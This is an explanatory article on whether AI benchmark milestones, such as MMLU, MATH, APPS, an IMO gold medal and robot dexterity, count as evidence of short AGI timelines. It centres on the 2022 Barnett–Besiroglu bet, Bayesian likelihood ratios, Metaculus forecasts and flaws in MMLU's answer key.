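# Which AI benchmarks count as evidence of short timelines? MMLU, MATH, APPS, IMO gold and robot dexterity as milestones

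## What was the 2022 bet on AI milestones?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Forecasters also pick a score that no system has reached, estimate when one will reach it, and treat the estimate as a clue to how soon AI will match human abilities in general. In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. These included high marks on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO, a yearly contest for secondary-school students) and a robot that puts away the dishes. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would reach no more than one of the seven by a set date. They were responding to people who thought dangerous AI was a few years off. Some readers drew the opposite lesson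 from the offer, arguing that anyone who gave such results even odds by 2026 must also think human-level AI was near.

### The terms of the debate

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. It could draft a contract, debug a program and learn an unfamiliar card game from its rules. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else is not AGI. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Their co-author Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001. They add that people now often use it as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable AI.

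Definitions of AGI still differ in ways that matter for the bet. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. François Chollet, a researcher who designs tests for AI, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high score that took enormous practice would count for less. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises all three definitions and argues that Hassabis's wording leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion. Whether a robot that can use a dishwasher is a milestone towards AGI therefore depends on the definition.

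Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or the human condition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Software that did most office work, cheaply enough that whole industries reorganised around it, would qualify even if it could not learn the card game. An AGI that its owners kept in a laboratory would not be transformative, because it would not have these effects. A person's timelines are their probabilities for when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060 has fairly long timelines. Someone with short timelines expects it within about a decade.

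Benchmarks become less useful for comparing systems as scores approach the maximum, a problem called saturation. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program must label, once separated strong image-recognition systems from weak ones, but most new models now score near its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the leading systems' scores are too close to tell apart reliably and are near the best observed. The paper measures saturation with an index, exp(−R²), that runs from 0 to 1. R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce.

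Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best 94%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 100, in place of the full count so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison. The standard error of the gap is then about 3.2 percentage points. Dividing the one-point gap by this error gives an R of 0.31, and the index is 0.91, which is in their highest band. If the fifth system scored 80% instead, the index would be almost zero. By this measure, 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they studied showed saturation. Systems can all pass the human score on a test without saturating it, because their scores may still differ measurably from one another.

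Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. If a company trains a model on a public website that includes a contest problem and its worked solution, the model can reproduce the answer without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Burnell and colleagues therefore want test-makers to keep their questions private. Privacy may do little to prevent saturation, though. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests resisted saturation no better than public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence either way.

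### The alarm

In early April 2022, a pseudonymous member of LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and the risks of AI, was alarmed by a week's worth of new research papers. The writer put more than 30% on the world having entered the "crunch-time section" of short timelines, with three to seven years left until AI systems reached "extremely dangerous levels of capability", sometime between 2025 and 2029. The post called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that steers money and careers toward the problems its members judge most pressing, to pull a "fire alarm" by campaigning among AI experts for limits on the use of computing power.

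That spring's papers had also impressed calmer people. Ruder's *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP* highlighted PaLM, a large language model from Google, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's system for making images from descriptions, and said that larger models and more data had brought unexpected capabilities. Language models had begun to direct robots too. Irpan's *do what i mean* (2022) described SayCan, in which a language model breaks a person's request to a robot, such as throwing away an apple, into steps: pick up the apple, go to the trash, place it there. The model has no information about the robot's surroundings, so SayCan restricts it to skills the robot already has and scores each proposed step. The person who had raised the alarm thought that a moderate amount of further work could combine pieces like these into an AI able to make long-term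 decisions and act on them.

On 10 April the writer apologised for the post as rash and ill-conceived and withdrew the call for an alarm. The writer still endorsed the stated probability of roughly human-level AI, but doubted that an AGI built along these lines would quickly improve itself out of control.

### The offer

By then the bet was already public. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the claim "strongly overstated" and feared that it would push effective altruism's leaders into something hasty. They offered odds without making a counter-argument. Whoever took the other side would win if AI met at least two of seven conditions by the deadline. For a deadline of 1 January 2026, the odds were 1:1, so both parties staked the same sum. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, they were 3:1 in Barnett and Besiroglu's favour, so the taker risked three dollars for every one of theirs. Since a payout eight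 years away is a weak incentive, they also offered to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts.

| Milestone | Threshold | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | Above 80% | The average must exceed 80% in every subject, not just overall |
| A very large training run | More than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or computing worth $1 billion | For a single model, at the cheapest major cloud provider's price, in 2022 dollars; self-driving projects do not count |
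| MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems | Above 90% | No calculators and no running of code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | Above 80% on the competition-level problems | Only one program per problem counts, and it must pass every test case (strict accuracy) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold medal | The questions must clearly be absent from the training data; the model need not be open-source |
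| Dish-handling robot | Errors in fewer than 1% of full loading-and-unloading tests, in less than 120% of the average human time | Ordinary dishwasher, natural starting positions, no pre-programmed movements |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Tesla's own published figures, over normal roads and weather, including mistakes that a human driver stepped in to prevent |

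To prevent cheating on any of the benchmarks, Barnett and Besiroglu would throw out results that broke the rules in the benchmark's original paper or came from a model that had trained on some of the test examples. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, MATH and APPS, banned calculators in MATH, reasoning that contestants rarely need to be clever when a program can do the computing.

The physical milestones had the strictest evidence requirements. A video of a robot stacking plates counted only if it came with failure rates and let viewers work out how long the robot took to stack at least ten dishes. An error was anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary kitchen. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed settling disagreements by emailing the robot paper's first author to ask whether the system met the terms. For the self-driving car, a major mistake was one that would have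 led to a gross traffic violation, a collision, a failed journey or serious danger to life without human intervention. One reader asked why only Tesla counted, when a rival such as Waymo might reach the milestone first.

Nothing on the list measures economic effect, which Barnett said was deliberate. People disagree about the speed of takeoff, AI's progress from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Those who expect a fast takeoff may foresee almost no economic impact until the very end, but even they expect good benchmark scores before AGI. Scores therefore seemed a fair marker for both sides.

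### Who took it, and who would not

Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version at $500 against $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, putting up $1,500 against $500. Helm-Burger wanted to show that the belief was serious, but was betting only on "frightening progress" toward runaway self-improvement by 2030, not on its arrival by then. Tomás B. said that being the only person to take the even-odds bet should perhaps count for something, but still expected to win.

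The short list of takers is weak evidence of what people believed about AI timelines. Several readers pointed out that money is worth little to someone who expects a catastrophe before the payout. One added that the 2030 version would tie up a taker's stake for eight years for a return of 33%, less than an index fund could be expected to earn. Paying the taker up front would have solved part of this problem. The economist Bryan Caplan had already done this in a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, and Yudkowsky would owe him money only if the world still existed in 2030.

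Another reader found it hard to connect the bet with the post it answered. The post put the danger at about 30%, and a person could accept that estimate but still refuse a bet that makes sense only at a probability above 50%, or above 75% for the later date. Barnett replied that the seven tasks fell well short of AGI, so anyone who agreed with the post should put the chance of AI achieving two of them far above 30%. He wrote that the tasks would be trivial for an AGI and very easy for a system a few steps away from one. It would baffle him if AGI were imminent while AI still drove cars badly, could not wash dishes with a robot and failed at mathematical word problems, because AGI would then arrive almost out of nowhere.

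The writer who raised the alarm replied that the danger came from AI with extreme skill at software engineering and an understanding of the physical world not much better than that of 2022. Driving and handling objects require excellent models of what a camera sees, as well as solutions to control problems that have little to do with symbolic reasoning. Of the seven milestones, the writer thought only MMLU and APPS were likely in that scenario, and was unsure about the two mathematical ones. If this is right, poor robot dexterity is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

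### Did the bet itself imply short timelines?

The sharpest criticism came from a reader who called it "a short timeline" to give even odds by 2026 to expert-level MMLU scores, billion-dollar models, 90% on MATH, 80% on APPS, an IMO gold medal or human-like dexterity in a robot. Only the Tesla condition seemed an exception. On this view, Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded most of the case for alarm that they set out to rebut.

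The case, as clarified later in the exchange, was that an honest pass on any of these tests by 2026 would be significant evidence that AGI was not many years off, even if the pass came before AGI. That would be only 14 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning. The case was also that AI could help to make better AI before reaching human level, since evolution, which is not intelligent at all, produced modern humans from ancestors who could never have solved an IMO problem. There was also a complaint that a bet settles only after the events have happened, while an alarm is useful only if there is still time to act.

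An offer of even odds, taken alone, shows only that the person making it thinks they will probably win. But Barnett also wrote in a personal note that he had less than an even chance of winning the 2030 bet, and that he took it because the odds were generous enough to make it worthwhile. So the critics were right that he expected rapid progress on the listed milestones.

He denied that the progress would mean much. He expected AI to pass all the benchmarks "well before we are at AGI-levels of capability", and he saw a "huge gap" between good scores and an economy that AI had fundamentally reshaped. He noted that AI had been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, and that whenever it excelled at one, somebody usually invented another that was a bit harder and, with luck, a little closer to what people mean by general intelligence. On this view, and given his remark about AGI arriving out of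 nowhere, the milestones are necessary for AGI but far from sufficient.

Barnett found it understandable that believers in a fast takeoff would infer short timelines from the bet, as his critics did. They think a minimal "seed" AI, able to rewrite its own code, could improve itself into superintelligence. Barnett did not share that premise. On the slower view, the world changes only when AI can automate a wide range of labour, and a test score falls well short of showing that. His critic asked exactly which capability a machine would still lack for AI research if it could invent a method to solve a new mathematical question. In April 2022, Barnett maintained that he and Besiroglu had offered only a bet, and he hoped to explain his reasons at length later.

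## How can a test score be evidence about when AGI will arrive?

Barnett and his critics could have agreed on how soon AI would reach the milestones and still disagreed about AGI, because they differed over what reaching them would show. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after an observation, lets both sides put that difference into numbers. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

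new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if AGI is near ÷ chance of the observation if AGI is far)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 10 is strong evidence. If a score was just as likely with AGI far off as with AGI close, the ratio is 1 and the score gives no reason to change a timeline estimate, even if it is impressive.

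### Two tests, with numbers

Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, or odds of 1 to 4. AGI counts as near if it arrives by then and far otherwise. This person waits to see whether AI passes two tests by the start of 2026. One is a quiz on school subjects, which any steady improvement in language models would be enough to pass. The other is a job trial, in which the AI must do an office job for a month in a randomly chosen trade, without special preparation. The chances of passing are illustrative.

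| Test | Chance of a pass if AGI is near | Chance of a pass if AGI is far | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in near AGI after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% | 6% |
| Job trial | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% | 15% |

A pass on the job trial turns odds of 1 to 4 into 15 to 4, raising the belief from 20% to 79%. A pass on the quiz barely changes it. For failures, the quiz is the stronger evidence. If AI cannot pass even the quiz, progress has gone badly wrong, and the belief falls from 20% to 6%. Nearly everyone expected AI to fail the job trial, so a failure there lowers the belief by only five points, to 15%.

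A test that AI would almost certainly pass if AGI were near, and almost certainly fail otherwise, would be strong evidence whether AI passed or failed. It is hard to think of a test that would do this several years before AGI arrives.

### Chess and the low bar

An AGI could learn to play good chess, so a machine that cannot learn this is not an AGI. Playing good chess is much weaker evidence that a machine is one. Some people once thought that a computer could become world champion only through progress towards general intelligence. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky concluded in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that the main lesson was about the game: it is "surprisingly possible to play chess without easy-to-generalize techniques".

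The people who had expected more from chess could have applied Bayes' rule perfectly and still been wrong, because they misjudged the test. A pass is evidence about how hard the task was as well as about AGI. Suppose the same person thinks it 70% likely that a task needs general ability, in which case the chances of a pass are the same as in the job trial. They think it 30% likely that there is a shortcut, which would give AI an 80% chance of passing whether or not AGI is near. If AI passes, they should raise their probability of a shortcut from 30% to 82%, but their probability that AGI is near only from 20% to 31%.

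Nobody knows in advance how much thinking a task requires, so the first impressive things AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. Yudkowsky calls this adverse selection. A long list of milestones makes the problem worse because it is more likely to include a misjudged task, and the 2022 bet depended on whichever two of its seven milestones AI reached first.

Failing an easy test is strong evidence that AGI has not arrived, but weaker evidence that it will not arrive soon, because abilities may improve suddenly. One reader of Barnett and Besiroglu's offer expected that skills a network develops for one task would suddenly unlock others, so that its scores on four tasks just before AGI might be 99%, 40%, 98% and 80%. Someone who saw only the 40% could wrongly conclude that AGI was far off. Another reader thought that an AGI might become dictator of every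 country on earth while still being unable to wash dishes.

### Date, method and special training

AI would eventually pass almost any test whether AGI came in 2030 or in 2080, so most of the evidence is in the date it passes. Suppose the chance that AI has passed some test by 2024 is 40% if AGI is near and 10% if it is far, and that by 2030 the chances are 95% and 85%. Learning in 2024 that AI has passed multiplies the odds that AGI is near by 4. Learning in 2030 only that AI has passed at some point multiplies them by about 1.1. Failure becomes stronger evidence that AGI is far, multiplying the odds that it is near by two thirds in 2024 and by one third in 2030. The critic who called the bet a short timeline relied on the date in this way by counting the years since AlexNet.

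The method matters because it can show whether there was a shortcut. In the chess-like example, finding one would return the belief in near AGI to 20%, and ruling one out would raise it to 79%. Yudkowsky checked AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go, in this way. After looking over the paper on its design, he judged that AlphaGo, unlike the chess program Deep Blue, came from fairly general techniques applied to its game. He therefore expected existing techniques to go further towards generality than he had thought.

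A physical task can have shortcuts too. One of the bet's readers imagined a machine that could handle dishes with almost no intelligence. It would be too big for a kitchen and would use vibrating trays, spinning rubber cones, an electromagnet to pull out the cutlery, and padding to protect the plates. The reader compared it to the cranberry harvest, in which growers flood the field and skim off the floating berries instead of building an arm to pick each one. Barnett and Besiroglu banned calculators and pre-programmed movements, which ruled out some shortcuts and so raised the likelihood ratio of a pass. But two readers objected that a real AGI could simply use a calculator, so the calculator ban tests an ability that it might not need.

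Training a model specifically for a test lowers the ratio, because it makes a pass more likely even if AGI is far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug fixes and other changes to real software. Many laboratories tune their models for it, and some people's job is to raise scores on it. Contamination is the extreme case, since a model that has memorised the answers would pass whether AGI is near or far off.

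The same survey offers a rare check on how much the chance of a given score differs between short and long timelines. Early in 2025 or shortly before, 421 people forecast that year's scores on five benchmarks and said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who expected this by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest. The rest were slightly more accurate, but by a margin that chance could explain, so the year's scores gave little reason to prefer one group's timelines to the other's. Epoch AI points out that a person can have long timelines and still expect high scores if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. However, most of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey compared short timelines with slightly longer ones and hardly tested the views of people who expect AGI in 2070.

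### What the odds implied

Let p be Barnett and Besiroglu's chance of winning the 2030 bet. At stakes of $500 against $1,500, they gain on average when 1,500p is more than 500(1 − p), or when p is above 25%. The taker therefore had to be more than 75% confident of winning. One reader reversed this and wrote that the pair had bet against a chance of more than 25%.

The offer therefore did not contradict the 30% claim. Suppose someone accepts that claim and is certain that two milestones would come before the danger. To reach 75% overall, they must also believe there is at least a 64% chance that AI would meet two milestones by 2030 even if the danger were far off (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.75). The 30% claim doesn't require that belief. Barnett's challenge had more force for the even-odds bet on 2026, where the corresponding chance need only be 29%, provided the person is sure that two milestones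 would come by then in the dangerous case.

The same arithmetic limits how much a taker could learn about the danger from winning. If a person put the danger at 30% and two milestones at 75%, reaching the milestones could raise their estimate of the danger to 40% at most, because 0.3 divided by 0.75 is 0.4. If they put the milestones at 50%, the limit would be 60%. So if this person thought the milestones were likely enough to bet on at 3:1, reaching them could not be a strong sign of danger for that person.

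Within months of offering the bets, after scores on MATH jumped, Barnett put his chance of winning at about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even points, so he no longer expected to profit from either.

### Seven chances to lose

Even odds on the whole bet could reflect much lower odds on each milestone. Suppose each of the seven had an independent 20% chance of happening by the deadline. The chance that none happened would be 0.8^7, or 21%, and the chance of exactly one would be 7 × 0.2 × 0.8^6, or 37%. Barnett and Besiroglu would win in either case, so about 58% of the time. At 25% each, they would win about 44.5% of the time.

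The even-odds bet broke even at a probability of roughly 23% per milestone, and the 3:1 bet at roughly 34%. So the critic was wrong if they meant that the offer implied even odds of an IMO gold medal, or of any other single result on the list, because someone who thought each result unlikely could have made the same offer.

Independence is a poor assumption, because a general advance in AI would help with several milestones at once. Suppose there is a 25% chance of fast progress, which gives each milestone a 50% chance, and a 75% chance of slow progress, which gives each a 10% chance. Each milestone's overall chance is still 20%, but successes are now more likely to occur together, and Barnett and Besiroglu win 65% of the time. If fast progress gives each milestone a 70% chance instead, the overall chance rises to 25%.

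| Average chance per milestone | Independent | Fast or slow progress | All seven or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 65% | 80% |
| 25% | 44.5% | 64% | 75% |

The figures are Barnett and Besiroglu's chances of winning. At an average of 25%, correlation turns a losing bet at even odds into a good one.

Correlation between milestones also limits how much evidence passing several of them provides. Two results that each have a likelihood ratio of 3 have a combined ratio of 9 only if they are independent given whether AGI is near. If larger language models raise scores on both MMLU and APPS, the second pass may add almost nothing. In the example where fast progress gives each milestone a 50% chance, passing two or more would raise the probability of fast progress from 25% to 68%. Inferring from fast benchmark progress that AGI is near would take a further argument.

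### One system that must do everything

Barnett (2020) had already written a much stricter test in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a question asking users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to predict when a single AI system would meet four conditions. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the wording of the first three as of 15 March 2026, and a copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market, includes the fourth.

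| Condition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Adversarial Turing test | Reliably pass a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to unmask it |
| Model car | With suitable hardware and human-readable instructions, assemble by itself a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 (circa 2021), or the equivalent |
| MMLU | Achieve at least 90% mean accuracy across all tasks |
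| APPS | Achieve at least 90% strict accuracy on the interview-level problems, with one program per problem |

At least some humans must be able to meet every condition. The system must also be "unified", meaning integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs.

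The question can resolve without a full demonstration if the developers make a confident, credible statement that an existing system can do all four things, or if a majority of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses vote that it can. The MMLU condition has also become easier, because the older wording on Manifold additionally required at least 75% in every subject.

The bet could end once two different systems meet its two easiest milestones, while the Metaculus question isn't satisfied until the hardest of its four conditions is met. If each task has an independent 30% chance of having a shortcut, there is a 67% chance that at least two of the bet's seven tasks have one, but less than a 1% chance that all four Metaculus conditions do. The question is therefore much harder to satisfy through shortcuts, though a company could still train one network on these four tasks and little else.

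80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls the definition too strict, because robots lag behind and a system that could do most remote jobs might still be unable to build the car. It also calls the definition too loose, because it requires neither work towards long-term goals nor new scientific ideas. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not feel comfortable calling whatever system resolves the Metaculus question AGI. The market is tiny, so the figure shows little more than that some people also think the definition is too loose.

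The forecast has moved a long way, and not always in the same direction.

| Date of forecast | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 50 years away | |
| Early 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2033 | |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | |
| After mid-May 2026 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The figure for 2020 comes from 80,000 Hours, and the rest from Metaculus pages of the time. Metaculus' list of questions shows that about 1,900 people had contributed by the latest reading. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found the same reversal elsewhere. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone it tracked who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

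A change in the median does not show which condition forecasters reconsidered. They may have changed their minds about robots but not about reasoning. The Turing test seems to be one of the conditions they expect to take longest. In early 2025 the median for Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was February 2029, only 14 months before the date for all four conditions together, although far fewer people had answered it.

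The date is hard to predict even when the bar is lower. Another Metaculus question concerns a "weakly general" system, which must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and explore every room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in a year. January 2026 passed, and the later Metaculus list gave September 2027.

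### Can any milestone serve as an alarm?

Yudkowsky works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His essay, announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), argued that no milestone short of AGI itself would persuade everyone that AGI was close. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Nobody reported the smoke in five of the eight groups of three. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care.

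Yudkowsky argued that people who see smoke stay put more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He expected AI to produce at most the equivalent of smoke, signs that some people would take seriously and others could always explain away.

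Yudkowsky used two historical cases to argue that if the people closest to an invention cannot see it coming, others have little hope of doing so. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky picked these cases because the predictions failed, so they do not show how often experts miss a breakthrough. He granted that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but argued that the two situations feel the same to the person predicting.

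He also described a conference panel whose members had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, a task that later appeared in the 2022 bet. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Within months, a new method raised scores from 50–60% to about 70%. The prediction held, but probably by a smaller margin than the panelist had expected.

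Yudkowsky revised his views after AlphaGo, so he accepted that a milestone can be informative, but he doubted that anyone could say how informative. If we had watched a thousand Earths develop AI, we could count how often AGI followed within ten years of a computer winning at Go. With only one Earth, we have to judge the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, and two careful people can give the same result very different likelihood ratios.

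Some of his readers thought an alarm might still be possible. One wrote that people leave when a fire alarm sounds partly because they have drilled since childhood, so perhaps people could choose a somewhat arbitrary AI advance and train themselves to respond to it. Another suggested asking researchers to say in advance what their personal alarm would be, or what they were confident AI would not do within some number of years. That would at least stop them from deciding afterwards that the task had been easy all along. A third added that researchers should also say how much warning their alarm would give.

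The computer scientist Oren Etzioni defended the idea of "canaries" whose collapse would warn that AGI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that canaries help only if there is ample time between their collapse and AGI. Otherwise, the time to worry is well before they collapse.

The unease in the essay also drew a mathematical reply. Before each roll, someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 expects to need 20 more rolls, even when the next roll will be the last. A forecast that never gets shorter can therefore be rational if breakthroughs arrive in the same way and earlier progress doesn't help predict the next one. Under that model, benchmark scores would be no evidence about timing, which is a much stronger claim than Yudkowsky made.

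*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an explainer on the essay's central idea, uses an IMO gold medal as its example. The medal would be an alarm if people widely agreed to expect general human-level reasoning soon after it. People had no such agreement about chess, Go or driving, and AI achieved all three without convincing most people that AGI was imminent. Barnett and his critics disagreed about the medal itself in 2022, before any AI had won one.

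## What does an expert-level score on MMLU show?

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) began as an attempt to write an exam that language models would not beat within a year. Models had beaten both GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, that quickly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that models had by then been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, and that existing tests did not cover most of that material. MMLU's questions come from subjects that people have to study.

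### The questions and the people who answered them

Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources. Some came from practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, which many American graduate schools use for admissions. Others came from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to virology and professional law, and each has four answer options.

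One college biology question is about a cancer that affects 1 person in 400 and is caused by a recessive allele, a version of a gene that does harm only when inherited from both parents. Students must work out what share of the population carries the allele but isn't expected to develop the cancer. The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. A student who remembers the textbook formula takes the square root of 1/400 to get the allele's frequency, 1/20, then calculates 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. A student who forgets to double gets 19/400, another of the options. Other questions only require students to recall a fact, such as when in pregnancy morning sickness usually occurs.

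In the standard procedure, a model receives five sample questions with answers from the same subject, then the test question, and picks a lettered answer. It gets no other training for the exam.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave two human scores for MMLU. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks, got 34.5%. The expert score, 89.8%, is an estimate. The researchers used the 95th-percentile score on the real exam behind a subject where they could find it (about 87% for US medical licensing), and made an educated guess for the other subjects. No single person would be expected to score 89.8%, because the figure describes something like 57 excellent candidates, each tested in their own field.

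GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions did no better than chance. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question-and-answer collections, scored 48.9%. Both models' scores varied widely by subject. GPT-3 got 69% in US foreign policy and 26% in college chemistry, and did better in college medicine than in elementary mathematics. It could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations, but it gave 3 as the answer to (1 + 1) × 2.

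Random guessing earns 25%, so raw scores overstate knowledge. If a test-taker knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives the score minus 25%, divided by 75%.

| Test-taker or threshold | Score | Share of answers known |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 34.5% | 13% |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9% | 25% |
| UnifiedQA (2020) | 48.9% | 32% |
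| The bet's threshold, in each subject | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4% | 82% |
| Expert estimate | 89.8% | 86% |

The correction is rough, because someone who knows enough to rule out two of the four options will get half of such questions right by guessing, instead of a quarter.

### From 44% to the ceiling

OpenAI reported an average of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra that December, just above the expert estimate. Google's figure relied on a special procedure in which the model reasoned in writing before answering. When it was shown the usual five examples and answered directly, Gemini Ultra got 83.7%.

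Because of differences like these, Mai and Liang (2024) reran the exam on many models with simple, standardised prompts in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, four points below OpenAI's figure. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 84.6% instead of the reported 86.8%, and Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn scored 78.6% instead of 81.2%. A model near a threshold of 80% can therefore pass or fail depending on the wording of the prompt.

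After Gemini Ultra, the top scores hardly changed. *MMLU*, a table of published results from There's AI For That, lists 90.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. Both averages meet the 90% threshold in the MMLU condition of the Metaculus question on general AI.

Part of the remaining gap comes from errors in the exam. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 100 questions in each subject and estimated that 6.5% of all the questions are faulty. Some are unclear or have two right answers, and for 1.4% of all questions the answer key is wrong. A flawless candidate would lose at least that 1.4%, and possibly most of the 6.5%, so a model that scores 90% has little left to gain.

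Small score differences between leading models also mean little by now. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of models on the Stanford leaderboard that Mai and Liang set up. Oh checked whether the model with the higher average also won in more than 60% of subjects, whether its lead was more than trivial relative to the variation between subjects, and whether the lead would remain if a fifth of the subjects were removed. Pairs among the top ten models failed at least one of these checks more often than pairs further down the ranking.

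### Above 80% in every subject

None of these averages settles the bet, because Barnett and Besiroglu required a public document showing more than 80.0% in every subject. A model that scored 95% in 56 subjects and 60% in the other would average 94.4% and still not meet this condition.

A model can fail a subject through bad luck alone. Ten of the 57 subjects have exactly 100 test questions. A model with a long-run accuracy of 86% on such questions, which is about GPT-4's reported average, has a 6% chance of scoring 80 or lower in any given one of those ten subjects. Its chance of scoring that low in at least one of them is 47%. If its long-run accuracy were 90% in all ten, that second chance would be only 2%.

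Real models are also much stronger in some subjects than in others, and the exam's faults are concentrated in certain subjects. In the sample that Gema and colleagues checked, nine subjects had no faulty questions, while virology had 57 in 100. One virology answer recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Some college chemistry questions ran over several lines in the source, and whoever copied them turned part of the question into option A and lost option D. The table gives the five subjects with the most faults, along with the best scores among leading models in 2024.

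| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Wrong answer keys per 100 | Best score, original exam | Best score, sound questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 60% | 93% |
| Logical fallacies | 26 | 3 | 93% | 100% |
| College chemistry | 25 | 21 | 65% | 76% |
| Professional law | 18 | 2 | 75% | 77% |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 | 94% | 98% |

So no model on this leaderboard met the per-subject condition in 2024, more than a year after GPT-4's average had passed 80%. The bet also allowed a group of models working together, but choosing the best model for each subject would not have met it either, since none scored above 60% in virology.

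Errors in the answer keys make it nearly impossible for a model to pass without having memorised them. College chemistry has only 100 questions, and the experts checked all of them. Someone who gave the true answer every time could score at most 79%. To get 81%, a model would have to give at least two answers that the experts judged wrong, by luck, by making the same mistake as the key, or by having memorised it. Barnett and Besiroglu excluded models that had trained on test questions, so memorising the key would not have counted. In virology, a perfect candidate would get about 67% if errors are as common in the unchecked questions as in the sample. That figure is less certain than the one for chemistry because the experts agreed with one another less often on virology.

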